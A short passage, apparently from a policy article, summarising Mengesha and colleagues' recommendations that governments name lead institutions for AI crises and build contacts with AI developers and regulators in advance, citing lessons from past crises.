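Some preparation costs little. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and checking whether officials have working contacts with AI developers, their customers and allied regulators. They cite a Chatham House review which found that governments built such contacts during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them. Britain reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for identifying which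 ones an AI crisis would require.
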